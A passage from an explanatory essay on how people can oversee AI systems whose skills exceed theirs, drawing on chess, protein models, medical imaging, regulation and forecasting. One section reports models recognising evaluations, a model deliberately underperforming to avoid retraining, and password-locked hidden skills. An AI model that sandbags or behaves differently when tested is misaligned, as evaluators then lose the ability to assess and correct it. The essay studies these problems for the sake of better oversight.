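| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, thirteen whole-number changes with this pattern and average must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would be significant with a standard error of 0.3, but might not be with a much larger one.

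The more serious problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control for the grandmasters. When the student was a program, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned much less than from positions that shared a concept. A grandmaster who has just seen a dozen strange solutions may start looking for strange moves, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players of this standard look for non-obvious moves anyway. Showing other grandmasters an equal number of unrelated AlphaZero solutions before the same final test would help to settle the question. Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, which seems right.

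The scoring also has a weakness. It measures agreement with AlphaZero, so a grandmaster who learned one of the program's blind spots, like those adversaries found in KataGo, would also have scored higher. Researchers can check for this in chess by playing the taught moves against strong opponents, but the equivalent check in biology usually requires a laboratory experiment.

### Features in protein and genome models

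Biologists have used sparse autoencoders to search their models for concepts without having to name them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large collection. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses one for ESMC, a language model trained on protein sequences. At one layer, ESMC represents each amino acid by 2,560 numbers, which the autoencoder has to reconstruct from 64 of its 16,384 features. To interpret a feature, researchers look for what the amino acids that activate it have in common.

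The features inside a protein model often correspond to things biologists already knew. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) found up to 2,548 interpretable features per layer in an earlier model, ESM-2. These corresponded to as many as 143 known concepts, such as binding sites, where other molecules attach. For ESMC, agents built on GPT-5 have described every feature and assigned 2,984 of them to ligand-binding sites. Some of these descriptions may be wrong. One way to check a description is to use it to predict which new proteins will activate the feature.

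*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) presents a model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. One of the model's features seemed to mark prophages, which are viral genomes lodged inside bacterial ones. *LAMBDA*, a separate benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature on other genomes. The feature picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, it averaged 0.636, against 0.680 for a classifier built on the same model. That is a respectable score for a feature nobody had trained to find prophages, but the label "prophage" is only roughly correct.

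### Features that match nothing known

Simon and Zou also found features that were active on coherent groups of amino acids but matched no existing annotation. Unannotated features are common in models of single cells, which learn from how active each gene is. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that 41 to 55% of the features in two of these models had no annotation.

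These features would be the most valuable if they were real discoveries, but they are also the hardest to validate. Researchers can check a feature for binding sites against a database of binding sites. They have no such database for an unknown feature, which could be a biological fact, a quirk of the training data or a by-product of the autoencoder. A missing match is also weak evidence when the database is incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that a leading database of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025.

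Indirect evidence is of limited help in interpreting unannotated features. In the single-cell models, at least 95% of these features tended to be active together with annotated ones, which could mean they belong to the same biological processes. But the analysis had sorted almost all features into just 6 to 12 groups, so nearly every unannotated feature was bound to share a group with an annotated one. The paper concludes that most of the unannotated features are probably not random noise, but leaves open whether they have any biological meaning.

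Researchers can switch a feature off and see what changes later in the network, as *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) does. This shows whether the model uses the feature, but not whether the feature corresponds to anything in a cell, because a model can also rely on false patterns. To test that, researchers have to alter the cell or protein itself.

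Some existing experiments can be reused. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* used experiments in which laboratories had made many mutations in a protein and measured how well each version worked. A protein lost more function when a mutation silenced a feature at more positions, although the features had not been fitted to those measurements. The features in that study all had known meanings, but the same comparison could be made for features whose meanings are unknown.

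In other cases the experiment is still to be done. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examined a model that predicts how much heat a nanobody, a small antibody fragment, can withstand. Some of the model's features corresponded to known stabilizers, such as bonds between sulphur atoms, and others to amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. To test the link, a laboratory could replace one of those amino acids and measure the nanobody's melting temperature. Doing this for thousands of features would be expensive. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) describes a separate problem, how to choose the features that are reliable enough to use.

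### Whether a record of reliability is enough

People may be justified in believing these networks' outputs even if researchers never learn to read the networks properly. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends this position for computer simulations and calls it computational reliabilism. It adapts an older theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people were justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone knew how a retina works.

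Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: tests of its code and its fit to the world, checks that its results hold when the assumptions change, the past successes and failures of similar simulations, and expert knowledge. Durán later extended this view to algorithms in *Beyond transparency* (2025), which calls an algorithm reliable if it gives true outputs most of the time. None of this evidence requires access to the algorithm's inner workings.

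The work on AlphaZero and proteins gives reliabilists a good argument that understanding a system's internals also depends on a track record. Researchers trust a probe because it was accurate on positions outside its training data, and they should trust the label on a feature only if it holds for new proteins. According to a paper on medical AI that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes, transparency can contribute to trust but isn't a sufficient reason for it.

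Humphreys objects that being right "most of the time" is too weak a standard for reliability. Suppose a face-recognition program nearly always identifies the right suspect, but one error sends an innocent person to prison. The error barely changes the program's success rate, yet he thinks it is reason to stop calling the program reliable. A reliabilist could set a stricter standard for serious errors, but showing that a program meets it would require a very long record. To be 95% confident that such errors occur in fewer than one case in 10,000, evaluators would need about 30,000 representative cases without a single one.

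A reliable algorithm is also different from one that its users have reason to think reliable. On Durán's definition, a doctor is justified in believing an output if the algorithm is reliable. But the doctor has to decide whether to believe the output before knowing whether the algorithm is reliable. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people in this position must assess the system first rather than assume the results are correct, because errors may have serious moral and legal consequences.

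Reliabilists can assess a system only on cases like those already tested. The FourCastNet model that researchers retrained without strong cyclones would have had a good record on ordinary storms, but it underestimated the strong ones. A reliabilist can correctly say that the model was reliable for ordinary storms and never for strong ones, but forecasters needed to know where that boundary was before the storm arrived. Philosophers call a version of this the generality problem. Any single output belongs to many classes of case, with different success rates, and the record doesn't show which class is relevant.

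Knowing how a system works can help researchers find where it will fail. A biologist who knew that AlphaFold2 looks for paired mutations, which antibodies and their targets lack, had reason to expect poor predictions for them before seeing test results. But that knowledge came from the program's design, and researchers have few equally useful explanations of what a network has learned by itself. Even the expectation about antibodies remained untested until laboratories had measured enough structures.

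## What overseers can require of a system they cannot match

The usual safeguard for an AI system is a person who reviews each output before anyone acts on it. *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring's advice to drug companies, describes this review as the legal backstop for AI-generated evidence and assumes the reviewer can assess the output independently. A biochemist cannot independently assess a predicted protein structure. Even reviewers who can do a task themselves may not be able to see what a machine's answer depends on.

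### Reading race from X-rays

In *Reading Race* (2021), Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. Radiologists cannot do this, and no known feature of the images reliably indicates race. (*The Lancet Digital Health* published the study in 2022, with Judy Gichoya as first author.)

The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, which here is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for "Black" than it gives a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

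| Information used for the prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data | 0.95–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from a different hospital | 0.96–0.98 |
| Mammograms | 0.82–0.84 |
| Body mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Recorded diseases alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Breast density and age alone | 0.61 |

The networks were therefore not relying only on build or illness to infer race. They could still identify it when the researchers cropped the images or added noise. *Not Color Blind* (2021) extended the finding to pictures of the retina, including black-and-white maps of its blood vessels.

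A diagnostic program could pick up the same information without anyone intending it. Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect diseases in chest X-rays, froze it, and fitted a new final layer that predicted race from its activations with an AUC of 0.86. As with the probes for chess concepts, this shows that the network contains the information, but the diagnoses may not rely on it. A radiologist reviewing the diagnoses could not tell whether they did. If the program missed a disease more often in Black patients, each miss would look like an ordinary mistake.

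An auditor with many patients' records can learn more than a reviewer with one patient's image. Suppose the program misses 10% of cases in white patients and 15% in Black patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 700 confirmed cases in each group. The auditor should count only cases confirmed by a later test, because the doctors who read the original X-rays may also have missed the disease more often in Black patients, and relying on their reports would hide the program's failures. A difference in error rates wouldn't prove that the program uses race, but the hospital would have reason to act on it whatever the cause.

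### Teams of people and machines

Reviewers can also make a good system's decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and teams of both. In more than 95% of the teams, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. On average, the teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

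How well teams of people and AI performed depended heavily on which was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the team scored 0.46 standard deviations above the people. When the AI outperformed people, as it does for anyone overseeing a narrow superhuman system, the team scored 0.54 standard deviations below the AI.

In one set of experiments, people identified birds in pictures with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule it.

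The comparison is slightly unfair to teams, because whichever did better alone in an experiment, the people or the AI, may have done so partly by luck. But the same researchers have since found a similar pattern with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. The teams scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, they scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some extracted figures may be wrong.

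Oversight may still be useful despite these results. The experiments measured things like average accuracy, and an overseer who slightly lowers the average may be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster. The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that someone who cannot match the machine could help by handling a different part of the task. For example, a biochemist has no basis for moving the atoms in an AlphaFold prediction, but may know that the laboratory cut the protein short, which the program handles badly.

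### What the EU's AI Act expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many that select job applicants or form part of a medical device. Developers must supply the system in a form that lets overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system. Overseers must also be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They should stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

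This wording does not require overseers to be able to do the system's job or follow its calculations. Overseers of a protein structure predictor could arguably understand its limitations by knowing which kinds of protein it gets wrong and what its confidence scores mean. Noticing anomalies is harder, because anyone with suitable software can see that two chains overlap, but a structure with the wrong shape may look normal.

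The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. This suits face recognition because people can compare two photographs, but two radiologists would be no better than one at noticing that a diagnosis depended on race.

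*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to establish that oversight is effective. One possible test is to plant known errors among a system's outputs and count how many the overseers catch. But the planted errors would have to resemble the system's own mistakes, and people may not know what those look like in a domain they cannot access directly.

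The oversight rules do not apply yet. The EU's amending regulation sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A system already in use by the date that applies to it will be exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

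The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) describes two other amendments that affect oversight. Under the first, organisations must support their staff in developing an understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that this understanding is sufficient. This is in some tension with Article 14. The second allows developers and users of AI to process sensitive personal data, such as race, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This makes systems like the X-ray program easier to audit, although the new article does not itself require anyone to look for bias.

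### Evidence in proportion to the risk

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, puts more weight on evidence about the system. Its 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first defines the question the model will help answer and the model's exact role. It then assesses the risk from two factors. *Model influence* is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence, and *decision consequence* is how much harm a wrong decision could do. Finally, the company plans and runs tests in proportion to that risk and decides whether the model is adequate for that role.

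The FDA gives two imaginary examples. In the first, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation for 24 hours. The model's influence and the consequence of a mistake are both high, so the risk is high. In the second, a model checks from photographs whether vials contain the right volume of a drug. A mistake could again do serious harm, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch. This lowers the model's influence, and the FDA rates the risk as medium.

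This approach suits machines that people cannot match, because it doesn't depend on a reviewer who could do the task. But the evidence may be hard to get. Suppose one participant in 200 has the dangerous reaction. To be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than 5% of reactions, the company would need to see it catch 59 in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). That would take about 12,000 participants, more than most drug trials enrol. If the company can't collect that much evidence, it can reduce the model's influence, for example by having a nurse check on everyone who goes home.

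The guidance seems still to be a draft. Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, described it as one in February, and the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page still listed the January 2025 version at the end of June. In July, Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. (Following an executive order, the FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the phrase in its documents does not imply that a system exceeds people at anything.)

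### Thresholds for abilities that nobody has

Some AI developers set thresholds for dangerous abilities. A threshold describes something harmful that a model might help people do, and the developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. Anthropic and OpenAI both distinguish help with known chemical or biological weapons from help with creating novel ones.

For known weapons, experts can write an answer key, and evaluators can compare what people achieve with and without the model's help. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this tests a person and a machine as a team, and that testing the model alone would greatly underestimate the danger.

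Evaluators have no answer key for novel weapons, and building a weapon to test its design would be indefensible, so they have to use proxy measures. They can give the model harmless research problems that require similar skills and check its answers against unpublished results, or measure how much faster experts solve such problems with its help. They can also ask specialists to judge its ideas, but a specialist may reject an idea that would work. In its September 2026 system card, a report published with a new model, Anthropic weighs evidence of this general kind against its threshold.

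Such evidence will often be inconclusive, so it matters whether a developer waits for proof of danger before adding safeguards or keeps them in place until it has proof of safety. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached an earlier threshold, which concerned help for people with only basic technical training. This was a reasonable response to the uncertainty, but it has a drawback if the safeguards also block legitimate research.

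These thresholds fit biological design models less well. These models generate proteins or DNA, mostly for expert users, so comparing novices with and without a chatbot is little help in assessing them. Proposals for governing them focus on training data, access and manufacturing. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the DNA model's training data, although further training might restore some of the missing ability. Other proposals would restrict the most capable models to vetted researchers.

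Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order for dangerous sequences. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported that some screening programs missed many AI-redesigned versions of hazardous proteins, and they worked with the programs' makers to improve the screening. The researchers did not make the redesigned proteins, so they had to use computer predictions to judge which would still work.

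### Systems that can recognise a test

AlphaFold has no way to treat a protein in the CASP test differently from any other, though its score may still be a poor guide to how it handles unfamiliar proteins. A general-purpose model with a superhuman skill may be able to treat tests differently, because the wording of a question often reveals that it is a test. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading language models could often distinguish records of evaluations from records of ordinary use. In a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead to retraining to remove the skill.

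Anyone who relies on such a model's scores therefore has to assume that it will behave in use as it did in the test. This assumption matters less when a model solves a hard new problem, because it cannot do that by pretending, so its success is good evidence of ability. But a low score on a test for dangerous skills may reflect unwillingness rather than a lack of skill, and a model that behaves carefully during a safety test may be less careful afterwards.

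Evaluators can look for hidden skills by training the model further. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide a skill unless the input contained a password, and found that training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore it. Nobody can write such demonstrations for a skill that no person has, so evaluators would need tasks whose answers a program can mark. Evaluators can also make tests harder for the model to recognise. For example, a drug company could add proteins with newly measured, unpublished structures to its routine requests.

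Regulators face this problem with medical devices that use generative AI. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that in August the FDA asked for comments on assessing these devices partly the way hospitals assess clinicians. Developers would first test a device's clinical knowledge, communication and safety, then try it in realistic conditions. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring would help, because an exam is weaker evidence about a model than about a doctor. A model that passes may lack many ordinary abilities that the exam doesn't cover but that a doctor who passes almost certainly has.

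### Choosing a drug candidate from a predicted structure

Suppose a company wants a drug that blocks a protein whose structure no laboratory has determined. It has 1,000 candidate molecules, of which 10 would attach to the protein, though nobody knows which. A program predicts the structure of the protein with each molecule and picks 50 to test, including 5 of the 10. Nine in ten of its picks are wrong, but 50 molecules chosen at random would include only 0.5 that attach, on average, so the program makes the search ten times as productive. Modest accuracy is enough here because the company tests every pick in the laboratory.

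An overseer should first ask how accurate the program is on complexes that differ from its training examples about as much as the one being assessed. The answer should come from a blind test, or at least from structures published after training ended. The overseer also needs to know how often the program placed a molecule correctly when its confidence score was as high as it is now. AlphaFold's confidence scores for protein chains are generally informative, but its scores for an attached molecule may be less informative.

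A second prediction program is a weak check on the first if both learned from the same public archive, since they may share mistakes. A laboratory test of whether the molecule attaches is much better.

The program's rejections are harder to check. Five of the 950 rejected molecules would have attached, and the company will probably never find out. If it tested 50 of them at random, it would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding any that attach. A more practical check is to run the program on an older collection in which a laboratory has tested every molecule, provided the program was not trained on the results.

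The overseer can also limit how the company uses the predictions. They are suitable for deciding what to test first, but not for showing that a drug is safe or deciding whether a mutation will make the protein resistant to it. Programs of this kind often predict that a molecule will stay bound after a mutation that should dislodge it. If the company records each prediction before the laboratory reports its result, it will gradually build a blind test on the proteins it cares about.

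Few rules apply at this stage. The FDA's draft guidance excludes drug discovery, and the AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. These exemptions are defensible because a drug still has to pass clinical trials. The rules matter more if the company wants a computer model to replace an animal test. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) describes a separate FDA draft, from March 2026, on such methods. Under that draft, the FDA would consider what decision the method will support, whether it reflects the relevant human biology, whether its results are reliable and reproducible, and whether it performs well enough for its role. A model's good record at predicting how molecules attach to one protein would be little evidence that it can predict liver damage.

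### Ordering an evacuation on an AI forecast

Suppose an AI weather model gives a 10% chance that a severe cyclone will hit a coastal city in three days. Officials have to decide whether to evacuate before anyone can check the forecast. A standard rule in meteorology compares the cost of acting, *C*, with the loss that acting would prevent, *L*. If the probability of the event is *p*, acting prevents an average loss of *p* × *L*, so it is worthwhile when

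*p* > *C* / *L*

If officials judge the harm from an evacuation to be one-twentieth of the loss it would prevent, they should order one whenever the probability of that loss is above 5%. The ratio depends on how they value lives, homes and disruption, and they can't get those values from a weather model.

The officials therefore need forecasts that are well calibrated around 5%, and it takes a long record to establish that. If the model gives a 5% chance on 100 occasions, about five storms should hit, but eight could easily hit by chance, so 100 forecasts are too few to distinguish a true rate of 5% from one of 8%. Severe cyclones are rare, so the record has to include other cities and oceans, which assumes the model is equally well calibrated there.

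AI models have tended to underestimate record-breaking weather, so the overseer should ask whether the predicted storm is stronger than those in the training data and how well the model has predicted such storms before. The model's track record should contain every forecast it issued in real time, including false alarms. Tests on past storms are less convincing, because developers may have chosen the version of the model that happened to do best on them.

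A second method is more useful here than in the drug case, because a physics-based model makes its forecasts differently from the AI model. Suppose the AI model detects 90% of dangerous storms and the physics-based one 80%. If their misses are independent, together they detect 98% (1 − 0.1 × 0.2). Acting on a warning from either model also increases false alarms. If each model gives a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases, and these are also independent, the combined rate is 19%.

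The two models' misses are unlikely to be fully independent, since both usually start from similar estimates of the current atmosphere. Human forecasters can help by checking whether the starting estimate puts the storm where satellite pictures show it.

The officials could order an evacuation based on the AI forecast alone, but cancel one only if the physics-based forecast agrees. They could also evacuate in stages, starting with hospital patients, who take longest to move. After a day, they can compare the storm's actual path with the predicted one and decide whether to continue.

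Evacuating the city doesn't change whether the storm hits it, so the officials will find out either way. They can add the result to the model's record even if the evacuation was unnecessary. The drug company can't do this for the molecules it chose not to test.

### Whether to wait for an explanation

Some critics would not rely on opaque systems for serious decisions, however good their record. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should design models to be understandable from the start. She thinks explanations added to an opaque model afterwards can misrepresent what it does, and that understandable models are often just as accurate. The X-ray study illustrates these critics' worry that a program could have an excellent average score while relying on something its users would reject.

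In the same year, Alex John London answered demands for explanation with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and he argued that insisting on explanations could harm patients if it meant using less accurate tools. This is close to the reliabilist view that a good record is enough. In weather forecasting, if an old method misses 10 of every 100 dangerous storms and a new one misses 5, waiting for an explanation of the new method leaves five more storms in every 100 without a warning.

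But the five storms that the new method misses may be the strongest, in which case it could lead to more deaths than the old method. An explanation might reveal this when the method's record does not. It isn't clear, though, how much explanations help the people who receive them. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly affect how well teams performed. In the 2026 analysis, AI that gave explanations improved people's performance more than AI that did not, but other differences between the experiments may account for this.

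Rudin's advice is easiest to follow when an understandable model does about as well as the opaque one. Nobody has such a model for predicting protein structures, so a company that refused to use AlphaFold would have to measure the structure or work without it. Refusing would gain the company little, since the laboratory will test the chosen molecules anyway. Officials preparing for a cyclone do have a physics-based model, whose equations meteorologists understand even though nobody can follow the whole calculation. They have most reason to want an explanation of the AI forecast when it disagrees with that model about a storm stronger than any on record.
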